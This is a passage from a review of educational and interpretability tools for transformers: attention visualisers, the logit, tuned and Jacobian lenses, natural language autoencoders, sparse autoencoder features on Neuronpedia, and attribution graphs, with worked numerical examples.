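The walkthrough explains normalisation in full, which *Transformer Explainer* does not. At each position, the model subtracts the mean of the list from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. A list of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so it becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. A learner who wants to code a transformer needs this step.

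Sorting is a useful example because anyone can check the answer. But it teaches probability poorly, because only one next letter is correct and the trained model gives it nearly all the probability. Three letters also can't show why models split words into pieces. A 2025 session covered by AI Engineer (2025) used GPT-2 to explain the splitting, comparing about 170,000 English words with the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

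Visitors can't enter their own text, and Cho and colleagues think that so much math at once may overwhelm beginners. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) recommended the page to readers who don't mind "getting a bit technical", which suggests a similar view of its audience. Bycroft's program can also draw GPT-2, but according to the project description copied on Ecosyste.ms, it doesn't download the weights because they take up hundreds of megabytes. Visitors can therefore see how large GPT-2 is but not what it computes.

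A later page uses an even smaller model for a better task. *Microgpt is a GPT you can visualize in the browser*, a 2026 announcement, describes a model with 4,000 parameters that learns to invent names. The task is better because it has many plausible answers. Visitors can watch the activations and click on parts of the model for an explanation. One early user liked being able to run the training as well.

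### A translation model in separate views

Gao, Shao and colleagues designed *TransforLearn* for students who already know some deep learning. They interviewed two university lecturers and surveyed 25 students who had studied transformers, all from computer science or data science. Even these students had trouble understanding how attention is calculated and how the two halves of the original transformer interact.

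That original design has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. TransforLearn uses it to translate English into Chinese, with six layers in each half. Students start from a flowchart and click on a component to open a view of it, then click further to see the individual operations. Heatmaps use red to blue for the data and yellow to green for the learned weights, so students can tell the two apart.

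Normalisation and the feed-forward network each have a detailed view. Residual connections, the paths that add a step's input back to its output, get only a short text and a symbol, because Gao and colleagues consider them easy to understand.

TransforLearn's most useful control may be the one that selects the decoding step, because it keeps the steps of generation separate from the layers. When the model translates "Why are you so happy?" into Chinese, the visitor can move from the step that produces "为什么" ("why") to the one that produces "如此" ("so"). The decoder's tables then change size as its input gains a word.

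Cho and colleagues object that opening each component separately makes it hard to follow a token through the whole model, and their continuous bands do solve this problem. Another drawback is the encoder, which models such as GPT-2 and Llama don't have. The encoder lets every English word draw on the words after it, so a student who moves on to those models has to learn that words can no longer do this.

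A display of the architecture doesn't need a model. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* follows a chosen token through ten stages, from splitting the text to the final probabilities, without running one. This is enough to teach the order of the steps, but a visitor can't test whether the picture matches a real model, which is a large part of what Cho and colleagues want beginners to see.

### Pages that draw only attention

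Some pages draw only the attention weights. *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (Parhar, 2025) reuses the GPT-2 file from *Transformer Explainer* to plot all twelve layers in 3D. Each layer has its own plot, with the heads stacked vertically and the tokens along the two horizontal axes. Visitors can rotate the plot, zoom in and point at a cell to read its weight. The page shows far more heads at once than *Transformer Explainer* but doesn't help visitors decide which ones to look at.

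The *Token Attention Visualizer* shows how attention changes as a model generates text. It loads Llama-3.2-1B by default and draws the tokens as dots. Blue lines connect the prompt to the new tokens, orange curves connect the new tokens to each other, and thicker lines mean larger weights. Visitors can move through the generation steps with a slider and hide weak connections by setting a threshold between 0.001 and 0.5.

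The page draws a single line between two tokens, but Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair of tokens has 512 attention weights. The page has to select or combine these weights, and its instructions don't explain how. If it takes an average, one head that puts all its weight on a single token adds only 1/512, or about 0.002, to that average. A fairly low threshold could then hide a head that matters a great deal.

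Attention diagrams are appealing because a line from one word to another looks like a reason for the model's choice. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's outputs this way, so a teacher should present the lines as a record of where information could flow.

### What these displays leave out

*Transformer Explainer* reduces normalisation, dropout and the non-linear functions to dots, and residual connections to lines. A visitor who points at one of these symbols gets a short explanation and a link to an article further down the page. Cho and colleagues regard these parts as support for attention and the feed-forward step. The instructors they consulted warned that the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners.

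That is reasonable for normalisation, but losing the residual connections is more serious because they determine how the layers relate to each other. Bands that pass through one box after another suggest that each step replaces a token's numbers, when it actually adds to them. Someone who misses this will struggle to understand why a tool can read an intermediate state, or why a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added.

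The feed-forward step also gets little space. It appears as a band that widens and then narrows, with an animation of the multiplication but no step-by-step view like the one for attention. In GPT-2 small, this step has about 4.7 million weights per layer, twice as many as attention. Cho and colleagues list it as a target for future work.

Only one of the 144 attention heads is visible at a time. The stated reason is again information overload, and a screen with 144 tables would be useless to a beginner. But paging through heads one at a time does not show how they work together. A visitor could look at every head that helps GPT-2 choose "Mary" and still not notice that some of them pass signals to others. One participant in the team's study asked to see this kind of interaction.

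The largest omission is what the numbers mean. Cho and colleagues note that lists of numbers representing text are harder to interpret than the images inside a vision model, where each stage can appear as a picture. Bycroft's page displays every number exactly, but the numbers are still hard to interpret, and the walkthrough in *LLM大模型可视化* says it is hard to tell what each layer is doing. It suggests that early layers may learn grammar and simple word associations while later ones capture more complex meaning, but the 3D model gives visitors no way to check this. On any of these pages, a learner can follow the word "visualization" from its embedding to the last layer without finding out what information about the word the model has computed along the way.

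## The case for translating intermediate states into words

Lincroft and colleagues argue for labelling each intermediate state with the words it comes closest to, because people can read words but not lists of 768 numbers.

Words also let a learner investigate a single prediction. In the workshop that shaped PatchLens, thirteen philosophy students tried this kind of readout on Llama-3.1-8B. One of them typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student had found something the output didn't show, but was unsure how to generalize from it.

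### The logit lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier state, which is a list of the same length:

logits at layer l = normalise(state after layer l) × unembedding matrix

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

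Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, whose entries in the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "France", (1, 2) for "Paris" and (−1, 2) for "Rome". After a middle layer the state is (3, 1). Many current models normalise the state by dividing it by its root mean square, here the square root of (9 + 1) / 2, or 2.24. That gives (1.34, 0.45), so the logits are 2.68 for "France", 2.24 for "Paris" and −0.45 for "Rome". If later layers then add (−1, 2) to the original state, the final state is (2, 3).

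| | State | "France" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the middle layer | (3, 1) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| After the last layer | (2, 3) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The lens shows "France" in the middle of the network, although the model's output is "Paris".

Nostalgebraist tried the method on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers tended to produce words of the right grammatical type, and the guesses improved in the layers after that. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer's top candidate was "oreceptor", but the model's final prediction was the correct "oregressive". In most cases, the final prediction was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

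The mathematics doesn't guarantee that intermediate states will translate into sensible words. A model could rotate its states in every layer and still make the same predictions, but the logit lens would show gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

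Even in GPT-2, the lens can miss information that the model uses. Nostalgebraist gave the model a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have kept enough information to recover the word, even though the readout didn't rank it highly there. So a learner who doesn't see a word in the readout can't conclude that the model has no information about it.

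### Reading a PatchLens grid

In the PatchLens grid, rows are token positions and columns are layers. Each cell shows the top-ranked word for one state, and darker shading means a higher probability. A word that the model splits into several tokens takes up several rows.

The easiest place to start is the last cell of the last row, which holds the model's actual prediction for the next token. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", that prediction is "Paris". Reading the same row from left to right shows how the candidates at the final "of" change from layer to layer.

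Clicking a cell opens its ranked list. As an example, Lincroft and colleagues use the cell in the row for "Tower" and the column for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a quarter of the way through the model. In its list, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

Because of the causal mask, the model has access only to "The Eiffel Tower" at "Tower", and nothing in that text makes a city a likely next word. "France" and "Paris" would be odd continuations, and they look more like facts about the tower that later positions may use. Lincroft and colleagues introduce the lens by asking what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at that layer, but this question is misleading for a cell like this one.

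Their Colosseum example shows the same thing. At the final "um" of "Colosseum", the list of ten words from the middle of the network includes "Rome", which the model will output after the whole prompt, but not the token that the last layer predicts immediately after "um".

When a visitor selects a cell, PatchLens highlights the region above and to the left, which Lincroft and colleagues call the cone. The cone contains the earlier positions and layers whose information could have reached the selected state. The page also highlights the cell's row and column, as a spreadsheet does. These additions address a problem in the workshop, where students couldn't connect an ordinary heatmap with the residual stream. Ten of the thirteen students had described themselves as slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps.

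The readout also works best on prompts where a single predictable token comes next, and most of what people type into a chat window does not meet that condition. If the prompt ends at a sentence boundary, the grid will probably converge on a punctuation mark. If the answer spans several tokens, the last cell holds only the first token.

### Why early layers often look like nonsense

The logit lens works less well on several other models than on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

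One cause is that later layers may add roughly the same thing to every state. The final scoring step depends on that addition, and the lens leaves it out. To measure the resulting bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each vocabulary item over many positions and compared the averages from the lens with those from the final layer. The KL divergence between them, which would be zero if they were identical, was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same comparison between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one gave 0.0068 bits.

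Layers can also use different directions for the same information. Belrose and colleagues found that the overall pattern of the states shifts gradually with depth, and often changes sharply at the final layer. A few of the numbers in a state may vary far more than the rest in some layers but not in others.

Another cause applies to Llama and Mistral models. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn final states into logits, but these models have a separate matrix for each job. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a browser tool for researchers and practitioners that accounts for this. By default it blends the two matrices according to depth:

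decoder at layer l = (1 − l/L) × input matrix + (l/L) × output matrix

In a 32-layer model, the decoder at layer 8 is three-quarters input matrix and one-quarter output matrix. This mix makes early cells easier to read without any training, but it can also make them show the token the model has just read. Visitors therefore need to know that the meaning of the words shifts from the first layer to the last.

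InTraVisTo's grid shows layers as rows, with the prediction at the top. Users can decode the whole state or only what attention or the feed-forward step adds. When Brunello and colleagues asked a Mistral model to reverse 13843234, it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the first wrong digit, where the model wrote 3, the feed-forward output in the fourth-to-last layer decoded to the correct 8. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it to the output. This is a plausible guess based on one prompt, and the grid alone can't confirm it.

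The tool also has a Sankey diagram whose bands represent influence, unlike those in *Transformer Explainer*. Their width depends on the size of each step's contribution relative to the state it is added to. Size is only a rough guide to influence, because a large addition may have little effect on the word the model outputs.

Some early states would be hard to read with any decoder. For example, when GPT-2 small marks the second "John" in the Mary sentence as a repeat, it computes something useful that no single vocabulary word describes.

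### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues deal with bias and drift by adjusting each state before scoring it. Their tuned lens has a matrix A and a list of numbers b for every layer:

tuned lens at layer l = logit lens(A × state + b)

The list b accounts for what later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts between the directions that different layers use. Belrose and colleagues fit both by running the model on ordinary text and minimising the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. The target is the model's own output, including its wrong answers, so fitting does not push the lens to be more accurate than the model. They used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 66 million in total. Fitting a full set for one model took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

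The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, which included GPT-2 and others of up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, so lower values mean better predictions of the text. The tuned lens also had much less bias. On a set of assistant conversations, a lens fitted to the base model LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna, a chat model trained from it, as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

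To check whether the lens used the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues looked for directions in the state that strongly affected the lens. They erased each direction by setting the state's value along it to the average, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that affected the lens a lot but the model only a little.

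This is good evidence that the tuned lens tracks the model's eventual prediction, but weaker evidence about what a state contains. In the invented example, if later layers add (−1, 1) on average, a tuned lens could add that to the middle state before scoring it, changing (3, 1) to (2, 2). "Paris" now leads with a probability of 0.67, against 0.24 for "France". The prediction has improved, but a learner can no longer see that the state was closer to "France".

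### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It identifies which words would become more likely if an intermediate state changed slightly, whereas the method of Belrose and colleagues predicts the model's probable output from that state. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes as one number in the intermediate state increases.

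Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write the method as two formulas:

J at layer l = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state after layer l at position t)

Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(unembedding matrix × normalise(J × state))

The average covers many prompts and pairs of positions where t′ is at or after t. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged.

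Later positions matter a great deal. A small push towards "Paris" at "Tower" may have little effect on the next word but make "Paris" more likely several words later. Gurnee and colleagues found that a version of the method restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens. They averaged over 1,000 prompts, although ten worked almost as well. Fitting needs no labels, but it requires working backwards through the model once for each number in the state, for every prompt.

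The readout is most useful in the middle of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Readouts from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the output.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the words correspond to something the model uses. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model probably reaches "Paris" by way of "France", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens gives every vocabulary word a direction in the state, so a researcher can replace the direction for "France" with that of another country and see whether the capital changes. It often did on two-step prompts like this one.

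One objection is that "France" and "Paris" may simply have similar directions, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. But Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, swapping the unstated step worked better than swapping the answer directly, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. On some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in multi-step arithmetic, each intermediate result had its own band of layers, in the order the calculation requires.

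The Jacobian lens still reads out single tokens. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to identify a black hole. At layer 24 the lens ranked "black" eighth, but a visitor couldn't tell from that word whether the state concerned a black hole or something else black.

Their Concept Lens uses such fragments as clues. The model completes each one into candidate phrases, and the method scores how well each phrase's representation matches the original state. Across five models with 2,400 prompts each, it placed the hidden concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts. The R-lens, a later variant that limits how much errors build up in the backward calculation, raised this to 54.5%. An older method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. Finding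 the right candidate was the main difficulty. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of prompts in every model.

One of their examples would suit a classroom. They gave a model two versions of an age puzzle, one consistent and one contradictory, and it answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Midway through, the readout was "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. A student who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect a difference.

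### Neuronpedia's Jacobian lens page

Visitors to Neuronpedia can try the Jacobian lens without writing code. The page shows words read from the model's intermediate states as it answers a question. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask a Qwen model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning first, and "spiders" is the top entry in the readout.

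This is easier to take in than a PatchLens grid. The visitor asks an ordinary question, sees a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and can understand why it belongs there. The grid gives more context because it shows where "spiders" first appears and which other words compete with it.

The page also allows swaps, so a visitor can test whether "spiders" affects the answer. Lin and Chanin warn that swaps are easy to overdo in smaller models, where changing fewer layers was enough. The page launched in July 2026 and supported 12 models within days, including versions of Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

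### Why PatchLens keeps the raw lens

Lincroft and colleagues chose the logit lens over fitted lenses. They argue that a tuned or Jacobian lens has to be fitted to each model, which limits how many models a tool can offer, whereas the logit lens works on any model that NDIF serves. They also point out that the logit lens uses the model's own scoring step, while a fitted lens adds a step that the model doesn't perform, and the page would have to explain that step before a beginner could read the first cell. They accept that the logit lens is less accurate and say so next to the results.

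The practical argument has weakened. Lin and Chanin offer Jacobian lenses already fitted to 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and Belrose and colleagues have released tuned lenses for common models. Storage is also manageable for small models. Either lens needs a square matrix for each layer. For GPT-2 small, these matrices contain about 7 million numbers in total, or 28 MB at four bytes each. For Llama-3.1-70B, they would contain about 5.4 billion, so they would realistically have to be kept on a server.

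The argument about the model's own operation is only partly right, because the model applies this scoring step only after the last layer. Applying it at layer 20 assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. That assumption is much easier to explain than a matrix of average sensitivities, which seems the best reason to start beginners with the raw lens. A tool could then let them switch to a fitted lens and see which words change.

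### Describing a state in sentences

A list of single words leaves the reader to guess how the words fit together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train one language model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

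The describing model and the rebuilding model both start as copies of the model under study. The describing model receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the program puts the activation where that token's embedding would go. The rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input and outputs a list of numbers the same length as the activation.

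A copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as an input, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they use reinforcement learning to reward the describing model for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, while training the rebuilding model to reconstruct activations from those descriptions.

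They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

variance score = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

Suppose we have only two activations, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), and the squared distance from each to the average is 2. If the rebuilding model returns (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), each squared error is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and returning the average every time would score 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

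Descriptions of a model's activations can help researchers trace odd behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

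In another case, they asked the model to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that this part of the description reflected something the model used.

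### When the description is wrong

The same description of the couplet also includes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", a line that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations and find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are false. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions.

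The variance score doesn't catch these errors, because it measures how well the second model can rebuild the activation. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a direct test of this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way. For another, they had Claude write false statements about each text in place of the initial summaries. A Claude model then checked the claims in the finished descriptions against the texts.

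| Initial summaries | Final variance score | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two scores are almost equal, although one autoencoder's descriptions were more than ten times as likely to be right. One likely explanation is that a few accurate details carry most of the information. Even when Claude wrote false statements, it nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that token, still scored 0.67.

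Reinforcement learning didn't make the ordinary autoencoder more truthful either. The share of its claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, descriptions become more informative over training. A description can carry more information about an activation while getting more facts wrong, but a beginner is likely to assume that "informative" means "accurate".

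The experiment used a fairly small model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own training configuration for that model. Claude could only judge the claims against the text, because nobody has a list of what the model was representing. Larger systems do better. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet the variance score for Opus 4.6 was only 0.61, lower than that of the much less accurate Qwen version. Variance scores from different models are therefore a poor guide to which descriptions to believe.

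Anyone can read these descriptions on some public pages. Neuronpedia hosts several of the released autoencoders and invites visitors to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English", a phrase that overstates the evidence. On *NLA v3*, a page for Qwen2.5-7B, a visitor can click a token and read a list of lines about the model's state at layer 20. Bars show how much of the variance the first line recovers, then the first two, and so on. A line can raise this score and still be false, so the bars don't measure confidence, though they look as if they do.

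Visitors have less reason to doubt a fluent paragraph than a word list from a lens, which can also mislead but looks incomplete and takes some work to interpret. A teaching page that uses these paragraphs should show the ones for several neighbouring tokens together, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across adjacent tokens are more likely to be true.

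## The case for showing learned features and the paths between them

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Neurons are also rarely at exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is active (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). On this view, a tool should first convert the activations into features, which are directions that each respond to one recognisable thing, and show those to the learner.

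Google's PAIR group, which writes explainers for beginners, gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. A model might answer it using concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature, but any one number in its activations could reflect several concepts at once. A list of active features could show each concept separately.

Not everyone accepts that learned features are needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as an autoencoder's features, and they trace the model's computations through neurons directly. Neuronpedia now has pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models alongside its features. If Arora and colleagues are right, a teaching tool might not need a second network to extract features, although even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret.

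### Rebuilding an activation from two features

The usual way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from the language model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Hanna and colleagues give the equations:

z = f(encoder matrix × h + encoder bias)

rebuilt h = decoder matrix × z + decoder bias

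The function f never returns a negative number. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The list z is often 32 times as long as the activation. For example, one autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature.

Training typically minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = squared distance between h and rebuilt h + λ × sum of the values in z

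The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets its weight. Some autoencoders use a different f that keeps only the k largest values, so they don't need the penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3.4, 1.2) and the autoencoder has three features. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then adds a bias of −0.1. The decoder bias is zero.

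| Feature | Direction | Dot product | Value after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shakespeare" | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| "nature" | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| "sport" | (−1, 0) | −3.4 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.9 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (3.26, 1.18). This is close to the original activation and uses only two of the three features. The activation's first number, 3.4, combines 1.8 from "Shakespeare" and 1.6 from "nature", so a colour scale for that number alone would reveal neither feature.

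The penalty causes the small error. With λ at 0.2, the loss here is 0.02 + 0.2 × 4.8, or 0.98. Feature values of 3 and 2 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but with a loss of 1.00. Features therefore almost never add up exactly to the activation, so even a page that lists them all leaves something out.

### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder produces numbered directions, so the names in the example above would have to be added separately. To name a feature, a program first collects the passages where the feature had its highest values, as Gerstner and Schütze did for neurons. It also calculates which vocabulary tokens the feature raises or lowers most in the final scoring step. A person could write a label from this evidence, but a language model usually writes it because there are thousands or millions of features.

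A feature's label depends on the text given to the labelling model. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, *np_max-act*, supplies the token at each activation peak and 24 tokens around it. This works for a feature that responds to a particular word, but it can miss the role of a feature that mainly predicts the next word.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a version that also supplies the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come right after the peaks. For one feature in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the older method's label was a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities", because the promoted tokens were all cities. Another feature had been labelled "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model. Its new label is "say 8", because the token after each peak was always "8". Lin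 expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, though he had not found an example.

One way to score a label comes from 2023 work by OpenAI researchers. Given only the label and a text, a language model guesses how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Suppose a feature responds only to "Paris", so its values on "from Paris to Rome" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. With the label "cities", the guesses might be 0, 8, 0 and 8, which would score 0.58, while the label "Paris" could score 1.

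A score like this tests only whether the label predicts when the feature is active. A good label doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because autoencoders can find readable features even in untrained networks. Hanna and colleagues say the best way to evaluate labels is an open question, and Ameisen and colleagues found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones.

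### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's page for feature 3256 of GPT-2 small is an example of what a visitor has to interpret. The feature comes from the residual stream after two of the model's twelve layers. GPT-3.5 gave it the label "terms related to the concept of 'axis'", and GPT-4o mini gave it "references to axes or systems of classification in various contexts".

Two lists of tokens appear below the labels. The feature most strongly promotes " axis", at 1.26, and " axes", at 1.07, with "wheel" and " crank" further down the list. It most strongly suppresses "esters", at −0.94. The promoted tokens fit the first label well, but none of them suggests systems of classification. GPT-4o mini may have based that idea on the texts it was given.

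The page also gives an activation density of 0.009%, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. In the sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, that comes to roughly 280 tokens. The feature is very selective, which helps explain why a page about one feature can be readable when a page about one neuron often isn't.

For a learner, the most useful part of Neuronpedia's feature pages is the live test, which runs the model on the visitor's own text and shows whether the feature responds. To test feature 3256, a visitor might try "The Earth turns on its axis", then a sentence about the Axis powers in the Second World War, then one about plant classification that never mentions an axis. A response to the first two but not the third would suggest that the feature tracks the word more than the idea. That result would not be surprising, since Ameisen and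 colleagues note that features tied to particular tokens are common in early layers.

Visitors can also start from a text. Neuronpedia's search runs the text through a model and returns the features that respond most. The search covers more than 50 million features and other directions, and can search their labels too. A student who searches only the labels is relying on the labelling model, so it's better to search with a sentence and then test the results.

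### AXON's moving graph

While a feature page covers one feature across many texts, 09Catho's *AXON* draws many features for one text as GPT-2 small writes it. The program runs on the visitor's own computer, where a small Python server sends the data to a 3D page in the browser.

For each new token, AXON runs the model and records its state after eight layers. A sparse autoencoder turns that state into features, and AXON keeps the strongest 5 to 30 and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia. It then draws the next token at random. AXON sends the token and the features to the browser together, so the visitor doesn't see the features before the token, even though they were computed first.

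In 09Catho's sample message for the prompt "The capital of France is", the token is "Paris" and the features are "European geography" and "Capital cities". Those features come from the model's state at "is", which it uses to predict "Paris". A visitor could easily mistake them for the model's reaction to "Paris", which it has not yet processed.

Each feature appears as a glowing dot that grows with the feature's value and then fades. A line between two dots means that both features were active at the same step, not that one caused the other. Features read from the same state can't affect each other, because the autoencoder computes them all at once. If the program keeps 15 features and connects every pair, one token can add as many as 105 lines.

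09Catho describes the graph as "a literal map" of the model's thinking. That greatly overstates what the graph shows, which is the state at one position after one layer. One of AXON's automatic checks tests whether a prompt about France activates geography features. Another runs the same prompt three times with random sampling turned off and tests whether the same features activate each time. These are sensible checks on the software, but showing that the graph maps causes would take a different kind of evidence.

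An active feature also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Watch a Language Model Think*, amaljithkuttamath gave GPT-2 small the text "Water boils at a temperature of". A feature for temperature was active, but the model continued with 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The feature indicated the topic but not that the number would be wrong.

### From active features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph is meant to show which features contributed to the output and to each other, information that AXON's lines lack. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph for one prompt and one predicted token.

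They begin by replacing the feed-forward steps of the model with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network has an encoder, a decoder and a large dictionary of features. But a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder reads the state before a feed-forward step and predicts what that step will add. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the feed-forward output of its own layer and every later one:

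features at layer l = f(encoder matrix at layer l × state at layer l)

predicted feed-forward output at layer l = Σ (decoder matrix from layer k to layer l × features at layer k), for k = 1 to l

The result is a replacement model made of features. The replacement for an 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original about half the time. The test used only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

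A replacement that matches the original's output only half the time doesn't describe the original well enough, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

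The graph has four kinds of nodes: tokens from the prompt, active features, errors, and candidate output tokens. The number on an edge is

edge = value of the source feature × weight of the connection to the target

Because so much is frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets 2.0 from the token "Dallas", 0.6 from a "state" feature and −0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 2.2, and if that is above the feature's threshold, its value is also 2.2.

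About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program therefore keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges usually remain.

People do the rest of the simplifying by hand, grouping similar features. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three different features respond to "Digital". Only the fact that the word starts with D matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

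### The Dallas graph

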